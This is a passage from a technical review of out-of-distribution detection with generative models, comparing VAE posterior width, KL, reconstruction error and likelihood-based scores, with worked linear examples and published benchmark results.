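No threshold on width can separate the novel inputs from the typical one, so the AUROC is 0.5. The posterior mean moves for (20, 0), and a score that depends on the mean, such as the KL, can use that shift. But the posterior for (0, 20) is identical to the one for (0, 0), the most probable input.

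The posterior describes uncertainty about z, assuming that the model generated x. No value of z represents an input from another source, so under the posterior, (0, 20) comes from an ordinary z and a noise value 20 standard deviations from zero. This result is correct given the assumption, but a novelty detector needs to test whether the model generated the input at all.

With a nonlinear decoder, the width of the exact posterior can vary with the input. If the decoder output f(z) closely matches the input, the posterior variance is approximately 1/(1 + f′(z)²/s²), where f′(z) is the decoder's slope at the inferred value. The linear model has a slope of √3 everywhere, which gives 1/4 again. With s² = 1, a novel input that lands where the slope is 0.5 has a variance of 0.8, while one that lands where the slope is 3 has a variance of 0.1. Novelty can therefore widen or narrow the posterior,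 depending on how steep the decoder is there.

### Errors that the encoder adds

A standard encoder gives each latent dimension its own σ, so its Gaussian q has no correlations between dimensions (the factorised or mean-field approximation). Training fits q to the true posterior p by minimising the reverse KL, KL(q‖p), which averages over q. This penalises q heavily for putting probability where p has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out part of p. The fitted Gaussian is therefore too narrow whenever the true posterior has correlations.

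Suppose the true posterior over two latents is a Gaussian in which each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The best factorised Gaussian has a variance in each dimension of

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

This is the variance of one latent when the other is known. The true marginal variance is 1, so σ should also be 1, but the encoder outputs 0.44.

Such correlations arise when two latents have overlapping effects. If x = z₁ + z₂ + noise, with a noise variance of 1/9, an observation determines the sum fairly precisely but gives no information about the difference. The posterior correlation is then −0.9, and each latent has a true variance of 0.53 but a reported variance of 0.10. In a linear VAE, training can remove this error without changing the likelihood, by rotating the latent axes until the posterior has no correlations. With a nonlinear decoder, the correlations can differ from input to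 input, so one rotation may not remove them all.

An alarm could still work if every width were too small by the same factor, because the inputs would keep their order and the designer could lower the threshold. Errors that vary between inputs can reverse the order. For example, if a familiar input has two uncorrelated latents, each with variance 0.5, the encoder can correctly output 0.5 for each. If a novel input's latents each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best factorised approximation gives each a variance of only 0.19. The novel input would then rank as less uncertain than the familiar one, even though its true variances are twice as large.

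A second error comes from using one encoder for every input. Instead of fitting a new μ and σ to each x, a VAE computes them with a shared network, which makes inference fast but less accurate. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss in the ELBO compared with the best Gaussian q* for that input:

gap(x) = KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) − KL( q*(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

An engineer can estimate the amortisation gap for one input by freezing the decoder, optimising μ and σ directly for that input, and recording how much the ELBO rises. Training reduces this gap only on the training data.

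In the two-dimensional example, the exact posterior has σ = 0.5 for every input. Suppose two encoders both output this value within 12 units of the origin, but farther out one outputs σ = 5 and the other σ = 0.05. A training set of a million points would almost certainly contain nothing that far out, so the two would have the same training loss. The first encoder's σ would be excellent for detecting distant inputs, but only because its inference there is wrong. The second would give those inputs the narrowest posteriors of all.

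A trained network usually extrapolates more smoothly, but the width it predicts doesn't necessarily grow. Many encoders use ReLU units, which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and finish with a linear layer that outputs log σ². Such a network is piecewise linear, so far enough from the origin in any direction, log σ² rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. If log σ² falls by 0.2 per unit of distance, the width σ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.07 over 20 units. Whether it rises or falls depends on the network's weights, which were not trained to make the width grow on unfamiliar inputs.

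### What happened in image models

Catoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained encoders behave better than this by measuring posterior width on four kinds of difficult image.

The novelty test used a VAE with five latent dimensions, trained on MNIST digits. The test inputs were images from other datasets, such as chest X-rays, and digits with shuffled pixels. Each pixel was swapped only with pixels in the same position in other images, so every position kept its usual range of brightness but the digit disappeared. The posterior widths did not increase on any of these inputs. The reconstructions also looked much like those of real digits, which suggests that the encoder had placed the unfamiliar images among the digits in latent space.

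To test the effect of corruption, they trained a VAE with 20 latent dimensions on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, reduced to 224 × 224 pixels, and then added increasing amounts of blur or pixel noise to test images. The posterior width stayed low and almost constant even when the original image was no longer recognisable. In a related test on digits, they averaged the whole dataset into one blurry image that shows no particular digit. The VAE gave this image a width of 0.17, against 1 for the prior. That is close to the median for real digits, 49 percent of which had wider posteriors.

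In a third experiment, the researchers blended one digit into another. For each of the 45 pairs of different digits, they decoded a representative image of each digit, mixed the two images in varying proportions, and encoded the mixtures. The posterior width should peak near an even mix, where the image could be either digit, but it did so for only 14 of the 45 pairs.

They also trained a VAE on patches of natural photographs, which vary in contrast. As contrast increased, the posterior means moved away from the prior and from each other, as they should. But the variances did not shrink, and at very low contrast they did not return to the prior's variance. Low-contrast patches were familiar to this model, so the failure was not limited to novel inputs.

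Two common remedies made no visible difference. Importance-weighted autoencoders draw several latent samples per training image and weight them by how well they explain it, which allows a more flexible posterior. Catoni and colleagues trained these on the natural patches with 5, 10 and 50 samples, but the variances still did not reflect low contrast. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), a standard approximation to epistemic uncertainty, runs the encoder repeatedly at test time with random parts switched off, then adds the variation in the means to the average variance. With dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5, it failed on the average digit, the blends and the novel images.

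The linear model suggests why better inference would not have been enough. The VAE for natural patches also had a linear decoder, but its prior was Laplace, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian. The result about constant variance therefore applies only approximately to this VAE, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that the problem is the model's assumptions about images.

### A scaling latent as a remedy

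Their alternative, the Explaining-Away VAE, adds one latent to represent overall scale. If c is this scale, which is always positive, the decoder outputs c·f(z) instead of f(z). A faint image no longer needs small values in all the other latents, because a small c explains it. When c is near zero, the output hardly depends on z, so reconstruction gives the encoder no reason to depart from the prior, and the KL term pulls the posterior back to it. For a linear decoder with one latent besides c, the posterior variance becomes

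1 / ( 1 + c² w·w/s² )

The change increased computing time on the natural patches by roughly 10 percent and helped in all four types of test. Widths on the patches decreased with contrast and approached the prior's when contrast fell below the noise level. The digit model's widths were larger on foreign and shuffled images, and its blends had a central peak for 44 of the 45 pairs. Widths on the X-rays rose with blur and noise. The width for the average digit was 0.36, which was larger than for all but about one in 10,000 real digits but still far below the prior's value of 1.

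A classifier that Catoni and colleagues trained on samples from the latent also benefited. Its output probabilities for blended digits and novel images were more spread out when the samples came from the modified model.

Whether this amounts to a novelty detector is less clear from the mathematics. For a linear decoder with D latents besides the scale, the researchers derive the approximation

c² (D + log c) ∝ ‖x‖² cos²(x, x̂)

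where x̂ is the reconstruction, which is the part of x that lies in the directions the decoder can produce. They point out that an input far from those directions has a low cosine, which lowers c and widens the posterior. But ‖x‖ times the cosine is just the length of x̂. If someone adds a large component in a direction that the decoder cannot produce, the cosine falls while ‖x‖ rises, and the two changes cancel.

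The two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Solving their equations with w = (√3, 0) and a noise variance of 1 gives these widths:

| Input | Standard model: σ | With a scaling latent: c | With a scaling latent: σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), typical | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| (2, 0), typical | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| (20, 0), novel | 0.5 | 6.7 | 0.09 |
| (0, 20), novel | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The width now varies, but an alarm that flags (0, 20) must also flag (0, 0) because their widths are the same. The novel input (20, 0) has the narrowest posterior in the table. Training would choose a different w for the modified model, but the width would still depend only on the first coordinate. The nonlinear models did better in the experiments, where the researchers had rescaled the novel images to the training data's range of brightness. Rescaling limits how much ‖x‖ can grow, so an image with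 less of its content in familiar directions gets a smaller c. When a camera is in use, a novel scene may also be unusually bright or high in contrast, so this limit may not hold.

The experiments also produced exceptions. When both models were trained on small chest X-rays, the modified one had an advantage on natural images but not on digits or clothing. When they were trained on natural patches, neither model's widths clearly marked inputs from the simpler datasets as novel.

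The evidence from larger and more varied photographs is limited. For ImageNet, the researchers trained on features from Inception, an existing image classifier, rather than on pixels. They trained ten models of each kind on the class "ball player" and compared posterior widths on five other classes. The modified models separated desks, wall clocks and bookcases from ball players with greater statistical significance than the standard VAEs did, but grooms with less, which the researchers attribute to grooms also being people. Both kinds of model gave scuba divers very wide posteriors, so a standard VAE's posterior does sometimes widen on unfamiliar inputs.

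Statistical significance is a weak measure of how well an alarm works, because a small average difference becomes significant with enough images. Suppose two groups of 1,000 images have normally distributed widths whose means differ by 0.2 standard deviations. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.00001, but the AUROC is only 0.56.

### Widths that follow ambiguity

Learned widths have a better record at detecting ambiguity. The main theoretical support comes from contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place two views of the same image, such as two crops, close together and views of different images far apart. Most contrastive encoders output a single point. Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, describes encoders that output a distribution instead, and illustrates the need for them with a photograph of a penguin that could equally be a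 seal or a beaver. The encoder should give such an image a wide posterior.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh proved in 2023 that a contrastive loss can produce such widths. Their method extends InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss, to distributions. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) summarises the result as showing that the learned distributions asymptotically recover the true aleatoric uncertainty of the process that generated the data. Intuitively, an ambiguous view has several plausible partners. An encoder that maps it to one sharp location incurs a large loss whenever the actual partner lies elsewhere, while a wide distribution covers the alternatives.

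The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular finite network has correct widths. It also covers only ambiguity in data from the process that the encoder learned, not inputs from another process. Kirchhof's aim for new datasets is close to the opposite of a novelty alarm. Benchmarks often give an estimator a better score for high uncertainty on everything outside the training distribution, but Kirchhof wants uncertainties that distinguish a new dataset's clear images from its ambiguous ones without being generally high. An estimator that fully achieved this would be good at finding blurred photographs of an unfamiliar dog breed, but would not flag the breed itself as unfamiliar.

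*Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with other uncertainty estimates. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of an input and predicts the hidden part's embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, instead of its raw values. Var-JEPA turns the embeddings into Gaussian latents, adds decoders that reconstruct the data, and trains with an ELBO. Gögl and Yau implemented it for tabular data and tested it on two datasets in which they controlled each example's ambiguity.

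The first dataset, SIM, contains 10,000 artificial examples from three classes. Each example has a random ambiguity score, and a higher score moves its features closer to those of another class. The second dataset contains 10,000 MNIST digits, each blended with random pixels. The share of noise is 0.75 times the ambiguity score, so it ranges from 0% to 75%. The latent uncertainty is the 90th percentile of the standard deviations in the latent posterior.

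Gögl and Yau compared it with four alternatives, all computed from the same fixed embeddings. Two use a linear classifier: the entropy of its output probabilities, and one minus its highest probability. MC dropout here means the entropy of predictions averaged over 20 runs of a classifier with dropout, and the ensemble consists of five separately trained classifiers. They report three measures:

- the rank correlation between uncertainty and the known ambiguity score
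- the AUROC for detecting the most ambiguous quarter of examples
- the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate on the examples that remain after discarding the most uncertain ones, averaged over every possible share to discard; lower is better

| Method | SIM: rank correlation | SIM: AUROC | SIM: AURC | MNIST: rank correlation | MNIST: AUROC | MNIST: AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
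| Latent uncertainty | 0.640 | 0.805 | 0.209 | 0.949 | 0.986 | 0.123 |
| Linear classifier, entropy | 0.339 | 0.692 | 0.272 | 0.476 | 0.773 | 0.054 |
| Linear classifier, one minus top probability | 0.313 | 0.668 | 0.267 | 0.462 | 0.764 | 0.054 |
| MC dropout | 0.560 | 0.599 | 0.013 | 0.379 | 0.763 | 0.025 |
| Ensemble | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.011 | 0.444 | 0.782 | 0.028 |

Latent uncertainty was the best guide to ambiguity on both datasets, and its ranking of the noisy digits was nearly perfect. It was much less effective at avoiding errors. Its AURC was 19 times the ensemble's on SIM and the worst of the five on MNIST. A score can rank noise accurately but not mistakes, because a heavily corrupted digit may still be easy to classify, while a clean one with unusual handwriting may be hard.

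Part of the gap in AURC probably reflects more accurate classifiers rather than better uncertainty estimates. In the paper's main experiments, a neural network trained on the SIM embeddings was right 69.5 percent of the time. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking of errors would give an AURC of 0.052, so the ensemble must have been considerably more accurate to reach 0.011.

Some design choices also favoured the latent score. Gögl and Yau used the 90th percentile on the two datasets with known ambiguity but the mean on five real ones. They also selected the trained model by its accuracy on the validation examples that remained after they discarded the most uncertain fifth, which favours models whose widths tend to be larger on the examples they get wrong.

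On the real datasets, discarding uncertain examples usually raised accuracy. On the Adult census data, a neural network's accuracy rose from 85.2 to 92.1 percent when it skipped the most uncertain half of the examples. On data about credit card defaults, accuracy rose from 81.8 to 84.1 percent, but the F1 score, which reflects how well the classifier finds each class, fell from 0.797 to 0.780, perhaps because the remaining half contained fewer defaults or ones that were harder to recognise. A safety monitor could have the same problem, since hazards are also rare.

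The most important detail for premise 2 is that the encoder was trained on the full dataset, including the corrupted examples, so noisy digits were familiar to it. The X-ray VAE of Catoni and colleagues was trained only on uncorrupted images, and its posterior width hardly responded to noise. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it fits the view that an encoder can learn to widen its posterior for the kinds of corruption in its training data. Such training is not always enough, as the natural-patch VAE's results for contrast show.

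*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes a related model in which a latent represents what hidden regions of a photograph might contain. Beside a pavement and a parked car, for example, the hidden region could hold a pedestrian, a fire hydrant or a traffic signal. At test time the latent's distribution depends only on the visible part. The paper reports that the resulting uncertainty correlates with the model's prediction error. That could be valuable to a driving system, but the uncertainty again reflects ambiguity, and an ordinary street with a hidden corner can be very ambiguous.

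### A width with the opposite sign

In Jeong and colleagues' model, a wider posterior does not always mean a more uncertain input. They added a Gaussian distribution and a KL term to SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, and trained the result on small photographs from CIFAR-10. They measured the Gaussian's spread by log det K, the log determinant of its covariance matrix K, which grows as the Gaussian widens. They measured each image's ambiguity by how much people disagreed about its label, using a version of the dataset in which many people had labelled each image.

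Images with narrower posteriors tended to have more disagreement, and the widest posteriors belonged to typical members of each class. The fitted line and the example images show this negative relation, and a footnote associates small variances with unique or outlier images. However, the paper's introduction presents the variance as a measure of uncertainty, which would suggest a positive relation.

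How the model constructs its embeddings may contribute to this. It draws a vector u from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance K, then rescales u to length 1, so only its direction matters. Doubling μ and every standard deviation leaves the distribution of directions unchanged but adds about 177 to log det K in the model's 128 dimensions. The KL term discourages this doubling but doesn't rule it out. A large log det K can therefore reflect the length of u rather than uncertainty about its direction.

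An alarm triggered by wide posteriors would flag this model's most typical images first. Triggering it on narrow posteriors instead might catch unusual images, but the designer would have to know in advance that the relation is reversed. The theorem of Kirchhof and colleagues doesn't establish whether posteriors should widen or narrow on unfamiliar images here, because Jeong and colleagues use a different loss and family of distributions.

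### What a monitor gains from measuring ambiguity

There is good evidence that posterior width measures ambiguity when the training data contain similar ambiguity and the objective rewards the encoder for representing it. The linear model shows that the width can stay the same on novel inputs even when inference is perfect, and experiments with standard VAEs are mostly consistent with this. The Explaining-Away VAE is the best evidence that a different model can do better, but its results are most convincing on small images and on inputs with matched brightness.

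Some novel inputs are also uninformative, which can make a width alarm look like a novelty detector in a test. Fog heavier than any in the training data is both, and an encoder that has learned to recognise lost detail may widen the posterior in response. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar vehicle is novel but doesn't give the encoder that cue.

Suppose an alarm flags 90 percent of ambiguous inputs and 2 percent of clear ones, whether or not they are novel. If a quarter of novel inputs are ambiguous, it flags 24 percent of novel inputs. On a test set made entirely of inputs that fog or blur has made ambiguous, it would flag 90 percent. Lowering the threshold would not help, because clear novel inputs have the same widths as clear familiar ones, so the alarm would flag both at the same rate.

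## Other novelty scores from the same model: KL, reconstruction error and likelihood

A model can still be useful when its posterior width is uninformative, because the same encoder and decoder also provide the KL from the prior, the reconstruction error and an estimate of the likelihood. Each of these scores can detect novel inputs that the width misses, but each also misses some kinds of novel input.

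### What each score detects in the linear example

The two-dimensional linear model shows the differences exactly. Its single latent describes only the first axis and has a posterior variance of 1/4 for every input, so the KL formula reduces to 0.32 + μ²/2, with μ = √3 x₁/4. Decoding the posterior mean gives the reconstruction (0.75 x₁, 0). The model also reproduces the data's Gaussian distribution, so its likelihood is exact:

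−log p(x) = 2.53 + x₁²/8 + x₂²/2

| Input | KL from the prior | Squared reconstruction error | −log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), typical | 0.32 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (2, 0), typical | 0.69 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| (20, 0), novel | 37.8 | 25 | 52.5 |
| (0, 20), novel | 0.32 | 400 | 202.5 |

An alarm on high KL flags (20, 0), which width missed, but (0, 20) has the lowest KL that any input can get. The encoder discards the second coordinate, so q(z|x) is the same for (0, 20) and (0, 0). No score computed from q(z|x) alone can separate them, including width, KL and any distance measured in latent space. The KL alarm that Ramakrishna and colleagues built for a simulated car would likewise miss changes that affect only what its encoder discards.

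Reconstruction error flags (0, 20) because it compares the decoder's output with the input. It can miss unusual inputs in directions that the decoder reproduces well. Suppose the noise variance and the data variance on the second axis are both 0.01 instead of 1. The model then reconstructs (20, 0) as (19.95, 0), with a squared error of 0.0025. This is lower than the average error of about 0.01 for familiar inputs, even though (20, 0) is ten standard deviations from the mean. The KL for this input is about 52, compared with an average of 3 for familiar inputs.

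KL and reconstruction error therefore complement each other, and the ELBO combines them. In this model the negative ELBO equals −log p(x), which flags both novel inputs. Likelihood looks like the best of the three scores here, but it can also miss novel inputs.

### Reconstruction error on images

Trained image models also reconstruct some novel inputs well. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes earlier findings that VAEs can reconstruct novel samples perfectly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report a similar result for an existing diffusion model, the Diffusion Transformer, which was trained on ImageNet to remove noise from images. It often accurately restored noisy images from a collection of textures outside its training data.

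The opposite error also occurs, because a reconstruction can be poor for reasons unrelated to danger. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling would raise the reconstruction error without making a collision more likely.

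They measured the effect with data from a remote-controlled car. The training set came from one building and the test set, 29,138 short drives, from another. An alarm called for human help, which they assumed would always prevent a crash. They compared alarms based on the VAE's negative log-likelihood with alarms from a network that predicts collisions directly from the camera image and the planned steering. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when each method left the car autonomous for the same share of the time.

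| Alarm | 50% autonomous | 70% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE negative log-likelihood | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Collision predictor | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Both combined | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 |

The VAE's score did worse than chance, since an alarm triggered at random half of the time would avert roughly half of the crashes. Adding the score to the collision predictor made the predictor worse. The score also detected novelty poorly, because its values for the two buildings overlapped considerably.

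The same VAE was more useful for transforming the collision predictor's inputs. McAllister and colleagues encoded each image, decoded several samples of z into images resembling the training building, and gave those to the predictor. This raised the share of crashes averted from 85.3 to 87.5 percent at 50 percent autonomy, but only from 50.7 to 50.8 percent at 90 percent autonomy.

### Novel images with higher likelihood

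Researchers had proposed low likelihood as a sign of novelty since at least 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that it can fail badly. Most of their experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow maps x to a z of the same size through an invertible network, so its likelihood can be computed exactly:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

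The determinant measures how much the network stretches or compresses space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Training data | Held-out images of the same kind | Novel images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
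| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the first gap amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms showed that the whole distribution had shifted, so a few outliers can't explain the gap. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, had the same problem. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

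In Glow, the log p(z) term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the determinant term was higher by a larger amount, so their overall likelihood was higher. The determinant does not fully explain this result, because house numbers still had higher likelihood when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow whose determinant is the same for every input.

### Why a good density model can rank novel inputs as more likely

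This result can occur even when the model's density is exactly right, as it is in the linear example. Suppose that novel inputs in that example come from a narrow source centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each axis. Their average −log p(x) is 2.54, against 3.53 for the training data, and an alarm on low likelihood has an AUROC of 0.006.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain such cases with a decomposition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. If P is the distribution of familiar inputs, Q that of novel ones and p the model, then

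average of log p under P − average of log p under Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

Detection requires the left side to be positive. KL(Q‖p) helps, because it is large when the novel inputs differ from the model's distribution. But if Q has much lower entropy than P, the entropy difference can outweigh it. For the narrow source, the right side is 4.30 − 0 − 1.77 − 3.53, or about −1. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, as H(Q) is here.)

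Input complexity is the corresponding explanation for images. Simple images tend to get higher likelihoods, and images of house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals. Kim and Yoon describe methods that correct for this by measuring how much a standard compressor such as PNG can shrink each image.

Another explanation concerns typical sets, the regions where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, samples lie about 55 units from the origin. The density at the origin is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample, but samples almost never land near the origin, so an input there would be highly unusual despite its high density.

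This suggests flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Li, Lu and colleagues object that typicality depends on which feature one measures. For example, the origin is atypical if one measures distance from the centre, but typical if one measures the average of the coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every sample.

### Repairs to the likelihood score

Several repairs followed between 2018 and 2020:

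- The typicality test measures how far log p(x) is from its average on the training data.
- The likelihood ratio subtracts the log-likelihood under a background model, which researchers train on images with some pixels replaced by random values. The subtraction is meant to remove the contribution of general image statistics.
- The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) takes the average log-likelihood over several models and subtracts its variance between them.
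- Likelihood regret measures how much the ELBO of one input rises when its posterior is optimised for that input alone.

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) proposed the last of these after finding that many existing repairs fail on VAEs. The score had the best overall results in the paper's own comparison of methods for VAEs. With the decoder held fixed, it equals the amortisation gap, so it detects novel inputs only if the encoder makes larger errors on them than on familiar ones. The encoder in the linear example is exact, so the regret is zero for every input and cannot flag (20, 0) or (0, 20).

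*Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Ran, Xu and colleagues, 2020) changes the training instead, teaching the encoder to give a wide posterior to training images with added Gaussian noise. The score is a KL divergence from that wide target, divided by its largest value on the noisy training images. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 both for FashionMNIST against MNIST and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.035 and 0.057 for the likelihood of an ordinary VAE.

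A perfect score on two dataset pairs is weak evidence that the alarm would detect other kinds of novelty, and Ran and colleagues acknowledge that noisy images do not capture the characteristics of real novel data. Their paper is also inconsistent, because its decision rule labels low ratios as novel but its results describe novel images as having higher ratios. An engineer would have to determine which is correct before using the score.

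### Bayesian VAEs

Another group of methods measures how much plausible models disagree about an input's likelihood. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) replaces the single trained decoder with samples from a distribution over decoder weights. It draws them with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which adds controlled randomness to training so that the weights keep moving among settings that fit the data. One version keeps a single encoder, and the other samples encoder weights too.

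For each input, they divided every model's likelihood by the sum over all models to get weights w, and computed

D(x) = 1 / Σ w²

D is the effective number of models that explain the input. With five models, D is 5 if all give the same likelihood and close to 1 if one gives a far higher likelihood than the rest. A low D triggers the alarm.

They tested it against the likelihood and three corrected versions of the likelihood, all computed with VAEs. In the last test, they trained the VAE on eight of FashionMNIST's ten classes and treated the other two as novel. The table gives AUROCs.

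| Score | FashionMNIST against MNIST | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Held-out clothing classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Typicality | 0.482 | 0.395 | 0.482 |
| WAIC | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |
| D, sampled decoders | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| D, sampled encoders and decoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |

Disagreement was clearly the best score, though much less clearly when the novel images were also clothing. The results for the repairs support Xiao and colleagues' warning. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, Ran and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.994 for the likelihood ratio, compared with 0.617 in this VAE. The AUROC of plain VAE likelihood on that pair also varied between studies, from 0.035 to 0.557, so a published figure is a poor guide to how another VAE will perform.

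Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, extended the comparison to three ways of sampling decoder weights. They sampled 200 models for each and tested every dataset pair in both directions. They also introduced two scores, of which the more successful was the standard deviation of log p(x) across models. These are their AUROCs with SGHMC, with the training data named first:

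| Score | FashionMNIST, MNIST | MNIST, FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.404 | 0.999 | 0.604 | 0.571 |
| WAIC | 0.558 | 0.999 | 0.624 | 0.622 |
| Typicality | 0.410 | 0.999 | 0.644 | 0.434 |
| D | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.804 | 0.853 |
| Standard deviation of log p(x) | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.925 | 0.947 |

Plain likelihood detects novel inputs almost perfectly when the model is trained on MNIST, but it does worse than chance when the training and novel datasets are swapped. Testing only the MNIST-trained model would therefore overstate its reliability.

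The standard deviation may do better than D because it keeps growing as the models' log-likelihoods diverge, while D levels off. If two models' log-likelihoods differ by 5, D is already 1.01, so a difference of 50 can hardly lower it further.

The way the weights are sampled matters as much as the choice of score. Bayes by Backpropagation, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight, gave the standard deviation an AUROC of 0.996 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, but took up to five times as long to train as an ordinary VAE. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through, adds almost no training time, but the AUROC fell to 0.199, so the standard deviation was usually lower for novel images than for familiar ones.

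These results support using epistemic uncertainty about the decoder's weights as a novelty score. They do not support an alarm based on σ(x), because both studies use the encoder's distribution over z only to draw the samples for estimating each likelihood.

### Where likelihood scores stand in 2025 and 2026

The problem remains open for images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that the likelihood ratio, WAIC, typicality, complexity corrections and likelihood regret all reduce a model to one or a few numbers. It instead keeps the likelihoods from every node of a layered model. However, it tests batches of inputs, and a monitor usually has to assess each input as it arrives.

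In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) found that novel inputs mostly map to "holes", regions of latent space that training inputs leave empty. New scores based on this finding separated novel inputs from familiar ones. But the evidence on holes is mixed. In McAllister and colleagues' car data, images from the new building usually had latent values that were rare in training, but seldom had values that never occurred in training. In the linear model, the input (0, 20) maps to z = 0, where training inputs are densest.

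Kim and Yoon's fix adds noise to each input before computing its likelihood under a flow. A separate pretrained network measures each image's similarity to the training set, and less similar images get stronger noise. The noise raises the entropy of novel inputs most, and adding it corrected the ranking across ten dataset pairs. The method worked about equally well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the flow's only information about the image is the strength of the noise, so the detection comes from the pretrained network's similarity measure.

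Likelihood has a better record outside raw images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared a flow's likelihood with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets, and the likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 0.858. They attribute the difference from images to weaker correlations between features and lower dimension, as most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. Likelihood may therefore work better for a monitor that reads a few dozen sensor values than for one that reads pixels.

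Their conclusion that failures are rare needs care, because they count a failure only if most other detectors do clearly better, whereas a safety monitor has to meet an absolute standard. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but this did not count as a failure because most of the others were below 0.5 too. On embeddings of SVHN images, the flow beat the six other neural detectors with an AUROC of only 0.584.

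### Why density alone does not determine novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better density models cannot solve the problem in general, because a monitor needs a different quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel are

p(OOD|x) / p(familiar|x) = [ p(x|OOD) / p(x|familiar) ] × [ p(OOD) / p(familiar) ]

A model trained on familiar data estimates only p(x|familiar). Without p(x|OOD), its value does not determine the odds.

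Density also depends on the units of measurement, while the ratio does not. If a sensor's readings have a standard normal distribution and an engineer replaces each one with its percentile, the percentiles are uniformly distributed. Every input then has the same density, so a likelihood alarm can't tell them apart, even though the conversion loses no information.

Their example has familiar inputs from N(0, 1) and novel ones from N(2, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The ratio of the novel density to the familiar one is e²ˣ⁻², which increases with x, so the best alarm flags high values of x. Its AUROC is 0.92. An accurate density model flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, which lowers the AUROC to 0.86. A model with its mean wrongly set to −10 gives low density to high values of x, which raises the AUROC back to 0.92. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that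 the best mean for detection is minus infinity, which is the worst possible fit to the data.

The example shows that a model that fits the data better can be worse at detecting novel inputs, but the badly placed model succeeds only because the designer knew the direction of the shift. If novel inputs came from N(−2, 1), its AUROC would be 0.08, while the accurate model's would still be 0.86. If the designer expects shifts of 2 in either direction with equal probability, the density ratio increases with distance from 0, so the accurate model gives the best possible ranking. A density model can therefore be a sensible way to detect a stated class of shifts. However, the accurate model would have an AUROC of only 0.06 against novel inputs clustered around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

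Stating the class also means deciding which differences matter. Li, Lu and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of breed frequencies gives a typical dog breed about a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed, so dogs look more novel. An engineer who wants to detect other animals should model only the two species, and so needs to know the alarm's purpose before training.

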